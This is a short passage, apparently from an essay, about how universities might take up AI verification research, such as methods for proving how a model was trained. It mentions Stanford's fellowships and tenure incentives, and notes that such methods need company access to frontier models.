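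Universities can move quickly. Stanford added AI fellowships within months and found its center's next science co-director in its own engineering school. Tenure may also be less of an obstacle than it was for physicists in arms control, because a computer science department would probably count a new method for proving how a model was trained as computer science. The professor who invented the method would still need a company's permission to try it on a frontier model.
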